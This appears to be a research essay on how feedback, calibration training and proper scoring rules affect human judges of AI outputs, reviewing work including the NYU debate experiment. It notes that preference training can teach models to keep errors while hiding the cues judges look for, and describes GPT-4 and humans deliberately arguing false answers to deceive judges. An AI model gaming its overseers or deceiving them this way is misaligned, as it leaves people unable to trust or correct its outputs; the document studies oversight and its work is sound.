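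Those nurses presumably learned much of this from experience, so people can learn something from outcomes. Kahneman and Klein think people usually learn quite efficiently, and will find simple, valid cues if they get enough practice and rapid feedback. But they also mention baseball scouts and managers, who had plenty of opportunity to learn and still put too much weight on a player's looks. Similarly, judges of AI text who already find a cue such as fluency persuasive may never look for a better one.

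### Feedback that lowers performance

Feedback can make people perform worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined the results of many earlier studies and found that telling people how they had done improved their performance on average, but lowered it in more than a third of cases. Whether the feedback was positive or negative made no difference on average.

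Some of those negative results must be due to chance. If feedback truly improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people in each group will still show a decline about 10% of the time. That is well below a third, so some feedback probably lowers performance. But the analysis covered feedback on performance in general, so the share could be higher or lower for people judging AI outputs.

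Kluger and DeNisi proposed that the effect of feedback depends on whether it directs a person's attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, such as to a worry about looking incompetent. Their results suggested that feedback works less well the closer attention moves to the self. If that holds for judges, the schemes that annotation companies use could make feedback less effective. An annotator who is close to dismissal may read "wrong" as a threat to their income, and a leaderboard turns every mark into a comparison with colleagues. Organisers could keep practice marks separate from pay and ranking, and use a different set of questions to decide who stays.

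### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up a pattern stored in the expert's memory. For this to work, the environment has to contain valid cues, and the person needs a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The idea wasn't new. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

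The conditions help explain why experience builds skill in some professions and only confidence in others. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, chess masters, test pilots and grain inspectors, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A person who judges AI outputs could be good at catching bad arithmetic and poor at catching a misleading argument, and a single accuracy score would hide the difference.

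Fast, clear feedback can still teach the wrong lesson. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid very early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, use this story to introduce wicked environments, where the conditions people learn in differ systematically from those in which they apply what they learned. In a kind environment, the two match, apart from random error.

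In their main example, a manager hires people by test score and then sees how they perform. The manager never finds out how the low scorers would have done. If the local university lowers its standards, the applicants change without the manager knowing. If new recruits get excellent mentors, the test looks better than it is. More data may not help, because it will be skewed in the same way.

The same problems can arise with AI outputs. When a reviewer accepts a piece of code, people run it and find some of its faults. Rejected code is usually thrown away, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked. The reviewer therefore hears about the errors they missed but rarely about their false alarms, and may become steadily stricter without any way of noticing. Known-answer questions solve this problem because the organisers can mark rejections as well as acceptances. Hogarth and colleagues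 recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In earlier experiments, people who watched simulated outcomes one after another gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong.

### Do AI outputs meet the conditions?

Kahneman and Klein contrast a burning building, which probably shows early signs before it collapses, with a stock, whose price already reflects any useful public information. Some AI outputs resemble the building, such as a program that calls a function that doesn't exist. The error is visible in the code, and a judge can learn to look for it. Other outputs may be more like the stock, because judges who act on a valid cue may make it stop working. When developers train a model on judges' preferences, the signs of error that judges notice tend to disappear, sometimes because the model stops making the mistake and sometimes because it still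 makes the mistake without the sign. If judges take references as a mark of accuracy, for example, the training will reward references, and wrong answers will soon have them too.

Where cues are real but weak, a formula may do better than any trained person. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies comparing human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Statistical analysis is better than people at finding weak cues, and a formula always applies them in the same way. But a formula also needs a reliable answer key, many similar cases and fairly stable conditions, so most of the difficulties of training judges apply to it too.

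Prompt feedback is easy to arrange for practice questions, since the organisers can show the answer within seconds. In live work, it may be late, ambiguous or missing. Kahneman and Klein warn about professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and poor feedback on long-term ones, because success at the short-term task feeds confidence in both. Judges who do well on known-answer questions may likewise feel sure of themselves on questions that nobody can mark. (Teaching people when to doubt themselves takes a different kind of feedback.)

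The number of cases a person needs varies greatly. Chess masters are estimated to need 10,000 hours, while a child can tell dogs from cats after far fewer than a thousand examples. For the rule that is right 60% of the time, the minimum was roughly 340 questions, and at CrowdFlower's rate of testing, a judge would have to label 1,360 live items to see that many. Rare errors are harder to learn because practice questions drawn from real work contain so few of them. A dangerous kind of mistake that appears in one output out of 200 would come up only once or twice in 340 questions. Organisers can add more examples, but this may shift judges' thresholds, as happened to the search-result workers.

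A judge of AI outputs may practise for three months on one model's mistakes and then get a new model whose mistakes are different, whereas the rules of chess stay the same from game to game. Hogarth and colleagues point out that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons. Changes from one model to the next don't follow such a regular pattern. Fabricated references might become rare in one version while some subtler fault becomes common. A judge who keeps looking for fabricated references will then find fewer errors and may conclude that the outputs have become safe. Regular refreshers with the new model's outputs would help, provided someone has already found out what it gets wrong.

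Practice with known answers can therefore give judges quick feedback and, with enough money, enough cases to learn from. It can't create valid cues where there are none or stop the source from changing.

### Teaching a shared standard

The best-studied alternative to telling people only whether they were right or wrong comes from workplaces, where supervisors and assessors rate others' performance. Organisations once tried to improve these ratings by warning raters about common errors, such as leniency, with inconsistent results. In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead. *Beyond rating accuracy* explains that this training gives raters a performance standard for each dimension they rate, so that they share an idea of what good performance is. Typically, a trainer describes weak, average and strong performance on each dimension, and raters practise on recorded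 examples. The trainer then gives explanatory feedback, comparing their ratings with experts' scores and explaining the differences. For example, a rater who gave a recorded interviewer four out of five for listening might learn that the experts gave two, because the interviewer twice changed the subject when the candidate raised a problem.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as the previous meta-analysis, from 1994, and confirmed that this training makes ratings more accurate. Borman's differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater orders people on each dimension, was one of the two accuracy measures that improved most. A rater who gives everyone one point too many can still score perfectly on it, because the order stays the same. So the training seems to do more than make lenient raters stricter. In signal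 detection terms, it seems to improve sensitivity more than it shifts the threshold, and sensitivity is hard to improve with bare marks.

There is also some evidence that training works by changing raters' ideas of good performance. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that trained raters' ideas came closer to a reference standard than those of a control group, and that raters whose ideas were closer gave more accurate ratings. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), another meta-analysis, found that training helped adults outside clinical groups read other people more accurately, and that the approach mattered more than the length. This supports spending money on better explanations before adding more hours, although spotting liars is harder than reading people in general.

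The evidence that the explanations themselves help is weaker than it looks. According to *Rater training*, earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, so frame-of-reference training could easily appear effective. In its own experiment, which used a stricter control group to separate the components of the training, repeated practice at rating was enough to improve accuracy. Some of the gains that earlier studies credited to a shared standard may therefore have come from practice.

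In most of this research, a rating counts as accurate if it matches the experts' scores. This makes sense for workplace performance, where the organisation decides what counts as good. But an AI system's claim about a drug dose is true or false whatever the trainers think, so the experts' scores can be wrong, as can the researchers' opinions that OpenAI used to screen its contractors.

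## Can feedback teach judges when to be unsure?

A judge who doesn't know the answer can often avoid doing harm by saying so. Suppose a judge gets 90% of cases right in one half of the work and has to guess in the other half, for 70% overall. If the judge recognises the guesses and sets them aside, the error rate among the remaining verdicts drops from 30% to 10%. A judge who can't recognise them and sets aside half the cases at random still has an error rate of 30%, and someone else has to judge the cases that were set aside.

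In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell made a similar point about AI systems. A system that is unsure what people want can usually do nothing while people deliberate or gather more data. Their counterexample was a driver whose brakes fail and who must immediately swerve one way or the other. Whether a judge can safely answer "I don't know" also depends on the job. A developer can leave a doubtful comparison out of the training data without losing much. But when a reviewer is unsure about an alert from a running AI agent, "I don't know" is safe only if the agent stops until someone finds the answer.

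### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and the share of cases the judge gets right. A well-calibrated judge is right in 80% of the cases where they state 80% confidence. A judge who is right in only 65% of those cases is overconfident, and one who is right in 90% is underconfident.

To put a number on this, organisers sort verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence *c* with the share *a* that were right. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts *n* in each group out of the total *N*:

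$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b \rvert$$

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts at 70% confidence and gets 39 right (65%), then gives 40 at 95% and gets 34 right (85%). The judge's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 7 percentage points.

Small samples inflate this figure. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives only ten verdicts, all at 80% confidence, will show an average gap of about 10 points through luck alone. With 200 verdicts, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. A low error also doesn't mean the judge can tell which of their verdicts are right. Someone who is right 70% of the time and says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help the organisers choose which cases to set aside.

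### Paying for honest confidence

If organisers want judges to state their confidence honestly, they need a proper scoring rule, under which judges score highest on average by reporting what they believe. Some natural rules reward overstated confidence instead. Suppose a judge earns points equal to the probability they assigned to the correct answer. A judge who is 70% sure of one of two answers and says so will average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points, but could average 0.70 by claiming certainty.

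The logarithmic rule is proper. The score is log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to the true answer, so 50% scores −1 either way, while 90% scores about −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.3 if wrong. Someone who claims 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points, so in practice organisers have to cap confidence at, say, 99%. If the judge's real chance of being right is *p* and the judge states *q*, the average score is:

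$$p\log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

The expected score is highest when *q* equals *p*. A judge who is 70% sure averages −0.88 by saying 70% and −1.10 by saying 90%. Organisers can add one point to every score so that setting a case aside scores zero. A judge who says 90% then gains 0.85 points if right and loses 2.3 if wrong, so an overconfident judge can finish with a lower total than one who set every case aside.

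Mild overconfidence lowers a judge's score very little, though. A judge who says 95% but is right 88% of the time averages −0.584. Saying 88% would bring −0.529, so the mistake loses about 0.054 points a case. Each individual score is −0.07 if the judge is right and −4.3 if the judge is wrong. Over 40 cases, luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.22, four times the loss the judge is supposed to notice. The judge has a 28% chance of making three mistakes or fewer in those 40 cases, and saying 95% then scores better than saying 88%. Saying 88% comes out ahead 95% of the time only after around 180 cases, all of which must be ones where the judge would have said 95%.

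The same mistake matters more when organisers use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. If they accept every verdict given with 95% confidence and plan for five errors in 100, they will get twelve.

Judges can learn when to be unsure from a summary of their results over many cases, such as "when you said 95%, you were right 88% of the time". They can hardly learn it from marks on single cases. Psychologists call such a summary performance feedback, and organisers need only an answer key to produce it.

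### Eleven sessions, or one

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments with this kind of feedback. In the first, people made 200 probability assessments in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each one. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The skill transferred modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

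*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) compared 15 people the researchers had trained three months to a year earlier with 12 untrained people and eight people who worked on calibration research, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. Everyone answered 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%.

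| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration score (0 is perfect) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Response to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

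The calibration score works like expected calibration error, except that it squares each gap between confidence and accuracy before averaging. Taking the square root gives a typical gap of about 11 points for the untrained group, 7 for the trained group and 10 for the researchers. The trained group did significantly better than both of the others. Its members were also wrong less often when they claimed certainty, on 4% of those answers compared with 15% for the untrained group.

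All of the researchers were underconfident overall, apparently because they knew a lot about overconfidence and overcorrected for it. Nobody had measured their calibration before they began studying the subject, but similar staff at an earlier institute, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident.

During the training, participants never learned the right answer to any question, only how their confidence compared with their results. Organisers who are short of known-answer questions could therefore reuse them with less worry that judges will memorise the answers.

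The comparison is weaker evidence that the training lasted. The groups were small, and the untrained people came from a job listing and were not randomly assigned. The last row of the table raises a more serious doubt.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had split the questions into an easy half and a hard half before anyone answered them. They assumed that two cities with similar populations would be harder to rank than two with very different ones, and likewise for distances and dates. Participants got 81.4% right on the easy half and 57.8% on the hard half, but their confidence differed much less than their accuracy. The 12 untrained people were overconfident as a group, yet ten of them were underconfident on the easy questions.

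People tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Anyone who judges difficulty imperfectly would show it, because their confidence would vary less between hard and easy questions than their accuracy does.

The "response to difficulty" in the table is the change in confidence from hard to easy questions, divided by the change in accuracy. At 0.30, confidence changes by only 7 points when accuracy changes by 24. The trained group was no better than the untrained group at adjusting confidence to difficulty (the gap between 0.30 and 0.37 could easily be chance). Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore questioned their own result. The trained people had been getting about 67% right at the end of their training, and the new test happened to be just as hard for them, so they might have been lucky. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff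 estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, and the untrained group on one where they got 78% right. The untrained group could therefore be better calibrated than the trained group on an easy enough test.

For a judge of AI outputs, the danger is usually overconfidence on harder questions. Suppose a judge gets 85% right on practice questions and has learned to claim 85%, then moves to questions where similar people get 60% right. With a response of 0.30, the judge's confidence drops to 77.5%, which is 17.5 points too high. If the judge claims 77.5% every time, the average logarithmic score is −1.08, worse than the −1 anyone can get by always claiming 50%. A rule that sets aside verdicts below 75% confidence would keep all of these verdicts, although 40% of them are wrong.

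Questions that can't be checked are probably harder on average than those in an answer key, since people write answer keys where answers are easy to establish. Calibration measured on the key may therefore make judges look better calibrated than they are on uncheckable questions. Organisers can reduce this problem by including known-answer questions that are hard for the judge and reporting calibration separately for easy and hard questions. A single figure for both can look excellent because underconfidence on easy questions cancels overconfidence on hard ones.

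### Better self-knowledge or just lower numbers?

People in the 1980 experiments may have improved quickly simply because they saw from their feedback that their confidence ratings were too high and lowered all of them. *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) points out that this works if the training and test questions are equally difficult, but can backfire if they aren't.

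Fischhoff and colleagues wanted a method that would improve people's sense of what they knew without hinting that they should lower their probabilities. They had 175 people sort 50 questions into three to six piles by confidence, and only then put a probability on each pile. Sorting made almost no difference. Participants were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, and still wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed certainty. Lectures on calibration hadn't worked either. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) had one of the few successes, by asking people to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing. In a debate, the opposing side supplies many of those reasons. However, Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that some people might take even a request to list reasons as a hint to be less confident.

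A much later test of a commercial course supports the suspicion. Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after three to four hours of online training. The course combined marks and performance feedback with exercises. In one, the trainee chooses between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays out with the probability they stated. Anyone who prefers the wheel has overstated their confidence and should lower that probability.

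The analysts did two kinds of task. When they had to give a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, they started out overconfident and improved a lot. When they had to say whether a statement comparing two cities was true, they started out underconfident and became more so. The course had lowered their confidence on both tasks, which helped on the first and hurt on the second. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, which makes the training look nearly perfect even though it made them worse on the second task. The analysts who improved most on one task also didn't tend to improve on the other.

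Kelly and Mandel had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking the test twice. They also note that the course covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better. Still, if they had used only the first task, they would have reported a success.

Stated confidence thus resembles the threshold in signal detection, which feedback can correct quickly. Setting aside the right cases requires something closer to sensitivity, because the judge has to know which verdicts to doubt. A judge who lowers every confidence rating by ten points will set aside more cases at a given cut-off, but will still doubt the same ones most.

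### An hour of training for forecasters

Better evidence that training helps comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose superforecasters Irving and Askell took as their model. The project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training in four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over the control group.

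The project's researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, another proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 70% to something that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A better Brier score can come from better calibration or from knowing more about the question, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers found separately that the training reduced overconfidence.

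The hour of lessons consisted mostly of explanation. Forecasters learned, for example, to begin with how often similar events had happened before, and those who said they had used this principle made more accurate forecasts. In contrast, people who had already spent a year in the tournament finding out what happened were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, so on this comparison the lessons helped more than the year of feedback.

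Some of the benefit may have come from effort, since in two of the four years there were signs that training helped partly because trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often. The analysis left out anyone who had tried 30 questions or fewer, and forecasters chose which questions to answer. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list training as one of several reasons for the project's success, along with finding talented people, putting forecasters in teams, forming elite teams of the best, and combining forecasts with new algorithms.

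### Is calibration one of the easier things to teach?

There is a reasonable case that feedback can teach judges when to be unsure. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence, and Kelly and Mandel's review of earlier work lists many more studies where such feedback helped than where it didn't. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players are all very well calibrated, and all of them promptly find out how their judgments turned out. Calibration training also achieves most of its effect in an afternoon, whereas Cen and colleagues' captioners needed months to reach the required accuracy.

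This is a good reason to give every judge the training, since many judges probably start out overconfident and it takes only an afternoon. But the bettors and bridge players keep getting results on the same kind of question, while people judging outputs that can't be checked get none.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without such results, people can expect to be well calibrated over a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. They suggested that efforts to train calibration may be misplaced. Suppose a new model answers 50 chemistry questions by the same unfamiliar method. A judge thinks there is an 80% chance that the method is sound, in which case all 50 answers are right, and otherwise all 50 are wrong. The judge can reasonably say 80% for each answer, yet the share that turns out right will be either 100% or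 0%. One expert check would settle all 50, so organisers who can get only a few checks should spread them across different methods and models.

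## What happened when debate judges saw the right answer after every case?

From February to August 2023, Michael and colleagues ran an experiment at New York University in which judges learned the right answer after every debate they decided. The judges also had a proper scoring rule, a leaderboard and group discussions of what had gone wrong. They did well, but all of them got the feedback, so nobody can tell how much of their accuracy came from it.

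### Stories the judges could not read

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were from the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The researchers kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

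Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters wrote or quoted, with genuine quotations highlighted. General knowledge barely helped with invented plots, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and the debaters then took turns. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability at every turn, and decided when to stop. In consultancy, a single expert had twice the space and argued for the wrong answer half the time. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 served as the debaters or the consultant.

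When a session ended, everyone saw the right answer and filled in a form. The judge had to explain why they had got the case right or wrong, and rate how sound their reasoning had been given what they knew. The debaters, who had read the story, rated the judge's reasoning too. Once all the participants had finished with a story, the researchers also held sessions to review debates about it that had gone wrong. So the judges got a lot of explanation as well as feedback on correctness. They also learned what it takes to defend a false answer, because they regularly did so themselves.

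The "right" answer was the one the question's author had marked as right, but debaters who knew the story thought it was probably or clearly wrong in about 3% of cases and debatable in another 10%. In those cases, telling a judge they were wrong may have taught them more about flaws in the questions than about debates.

### A charge for every extra round

Judges were scored with the logarithmic rule, minus a small charge for each round they asked for:

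$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge could carry on until the debaters had quoted the whole story.

Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round at 0.05 because a judge who is 90% sure would make up for it by becoming only two percentage points surer. But the next round may instead bring a good objection that makes the judge less sure. If a round is equally likely to raise or lower the judge's confidence, it has to change that confidence by nearly eight points to make up for the penalty, or by about 13 points if the judge starts at 50%. The penalty was therefore a stronger reason to stop than it looks. The researchers found that judges often stopped too early, and suspected that the time and effort of another round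 also discouraged them from continuing.

One debate, which the researchers chose as a clear example, shows how much a round can help a judge. The question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability, partly because they thought the honest debater hadn't quoted anything about arms. The honest debater pointed out that one of the quotations mentioned a cache of small arms, and later quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge admitted the oversight, noticed that the other side had not contested the evidence, and ended up 99% confident in the right answer.

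That verdict scored about −0.15, and nearly all of that was the penalty for extra rounds. If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, the score would have been about −1.8. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer to the same question, the judge did not find the right one.

### Accuracy and confidence

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
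| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Verdicts that were right | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Expected calibration error (points) | 11 | 17 | 16 | 17 |

Across the 413 sessions, judges scored highest with human debate. Its lead of ten points over human consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because so many of the questions were debatable. Human debates also needed less material, showing the judge an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in human consultancies.

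The conditions ran at different times. Consultancy began in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, by which time many judges had months of practice with human debates. If practice helped judges in general, it should have favoured consultancy, so it probably doesn't explain why judges did better with debate. However, the consultants had also been practising, including at deception. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

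With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so poorly that judges often noticed, but they never fully stopped suspecting it of lying when it argued for the right answer.

Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they reported 90–100% confidence. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time, four percentage points above the rate for all human-debate verdicts. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

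This overconfidence lowered the judges' average scores. The average judge beat −1, the score for saying 50% immediately, only in human debates. If every judge in the human debates had said 84% each time, their average would have been roughly −0.75, including the penalty for rounds, instead of −0.89. In human consultancy, saying 74% each time would have averaged about −1.0 instead of −1.24. The judges did worse than this even though the interface showed them the score they would get under either answer before they submitted a verdict.

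Some judges were much better than others. The top two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Part of this spread is luck, since judges averaged only about eight human debates each. A statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to the results implies a smaller spread in human debates, with a judge one standard deviation below average right about 79% of the time and a judge one standard deviation above average right about 90% of the time. For GPT-4 consultancies, the same model implies a much wider range, from about 52% to 97%. Seventy-six sessions are too few to estimate that range precisely, but it would make sense if some judges had learned to question GPT-4 in ways that exposed when it was arguing for a wrong answer and others hadn't.

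### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer, and labelled the causes. One case could have several.

| Cause | Share of wrong debate verdicts | Share of wrong consultancy verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
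| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing their mind | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Honest side did not answer the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |

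The percentages come from about 24 wrong debate verdicts and 25 wrong consultancy verdicts, so "25%" means six debates. The researchers labelled only the mistakes, and they knew the right answers when they did. Stopping after one round might be just as common among correct verdicts, in which case it would not be a major cause of the mistakes.

Still, early stopping probably does harm in a debate, because a judge who stops after the opening statements never hears the replies. As an easy remedy, Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait one more round after the first, and after any change of mind. This could have affected up to a third of the wrong debate verdicts.

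Inattention is harder to correct. The judge in the Pashkov debate misread a quotation that was on the screen and was lucky to get another round. Judges can learn from feedback that they miss things, but they still have to notice the next one. False intuitions look easier to correct, provided that the same ones keep coming up. They probably didn't, since each case had a new story.

In consultancy, the biggest problem was that the dishonest expert hid the decisive passage and no opponent was there to point it out. Judges can get better at asking questions, and careful questioning sometimes brought out the right evidence. But a judge who gets no contrary evidence still can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. The researchers expected this problem to get worse with cleverer experts and larger bodies of evidence.

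Almost half of the wrong debate verdicts involved an honest debater who had failed to use good evidence. No training of judges would fix that directly, although a judge who asks the right question may prompt the debater to find it. (The arguments too long to check that had troubled earlier debate experiments were not a significant problem here.)

### Lasting habits and passing tells

The advice from the review sessions mixes two very different things. Some of it consists of habits that should help against almost any expert:

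- Press for a lot of evidence, especially when there is no second debater to supply it.
- Ask for the text around a quotation, or for parts of the story that the expert has avoided, even at random.
- Put the best case for the other answer to the expert, and ask for evidence against it.
- Don't trust an expert just because they respond politely to your questions.
- If you aren't learning anything, stop and state a low confidence.

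The error table adds another habit, waiting for the reply before deciding. All of these habits work by getting more evidence or by not claiming more than the evidence supports, and none depends on who the expert is.

The rest of the advice covers signs specific to GPT-4 that could reveal the right answer. Participants recommended asking it about the other answer, because its reply would often show which one was right. They also suggested asking for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal the right answer even when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong one. If it offered few quotations, or quotations that had little to do with its argument, it was probably lying, because it was bad at presenting evidence misleadingly. Michael and colleagues attributed this weakness partly to training that had made the model helpful and honest.

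Feedback on correctness teaches judges tells, the signs that a debater or consultant is arguing for the wrong answer, faster than anything else. A judge who asks GPT-4 for a summary and is then told "right" several times in a row has found a reliable cue, but can't know that it is specific to one model from 2023. In the review sessions, participants could see human tells disappear, because the dishonest side was getting advice too. Judges learned to ask for evidence for the other answer, while consultants learned to say that the text contained none and to act cooperatively if the judge became suspicious.

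Without being told to punish lies heavily, judges usually came to decide against any debater they had caught in an obvious lie. This rule works well if honest debaters never say anything false. At NYU, however, honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because they thought it would help. A false statement from the honest side contributed to 8% of the wrong debate verdicts. The rule should become more reliable as honest debaters become more careful.

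### How much did the feedback add?

The experiment compared debate with consultancy and gave everyone feedback in both, so no group of judges worked without it. The researchers gave feedback immediately to get judges up to standard quickly, because they wanted to know how well debate works between skilled people and could collect only a limited number of cases. They warned in a footnote that once people deploy AI debate, "such feedback will not necessarily be available."

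The paper reports no analysis of whether judges improved with practice, which would be another way to look for an effect. The researchers released the debates, so others could attempt one, but the data would be unlikely to give a clear answer. If accuracy rose from 80% in the first 77 human debates to 88% in the last 77, a standard test would detect the change only about a quarter of the time. The group of participants also changed between spring and summer. The debaters were learning too, so judges could have improved a great deal without becoming more accurate, because the lies they faced were also getting better.

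A randomised trial of feedback would need about 325 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 88% accuracy. That is more than four times as many human debates as the NYU team collected in half a year.

Michael and colleagues hoped that more training would remove many of the judges' errors. It may, but these judges were already getting marks, forms and discussions, and they still missed arguments and stopped too soon. Without knowing when the judges made these mistakes, one can't tell whether the mistakes faded with experience or persisted after months of feedback.

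### Judges with other kinds of preparation

Debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in an earlier experiment with questions from the same collection. In that experiment, reported in *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges could skim the story for 90 seconds before reading a short exchange that ended after a single refutation. Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their debates worked better: judges could ask questions, debates could always go on for another round, and judges had to rely on the debaters because they had no access to the story.

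A later experiment makes the first of these reasons less likely. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models debated the same type of question for exactly three rounds before human judges. Judges who could ask questions were as accurate as those who only read the finished transcript. None of the judges saw the story, so the change in what judges could see for themselves may have mattered more than the chance to interact.

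These judges were prepared differently from NYU's. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation company, paid them $35 an hour, and trained them for a week on 24 easy questions about magazine articles. After each verdict, judges saw the right answer and a score meant to encourage them to report their confidence honestly. In a second week, they judged 24 hard questions without seeing the right answers. The researchers then kept 21 of the 30, based on how often they agreed with the others and how well they explained their verdicts. From then on, the judges got no feedback. The researchers wanted to imitate a world in which easy questions have known answers and hard ones don't.

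The judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. They had already judged several earlier batches without feedback, and their accuracy in debates that they only read stayed between 86% and 92% across batches, even as the researchers changed the debaters and the prompts. So judges can do very well without being told the right answer after every case. This doesn't show that the feedback at NYU was useless, because almost everything else differed too: here the debaters were AI models, the number of rounds was fixed, and the researchers had dropped nine of the 30 recruits. Selecting judges by agreement can reward shared mistakes, but the researchers later checked and found that the answer key would have given a very similar ranking.

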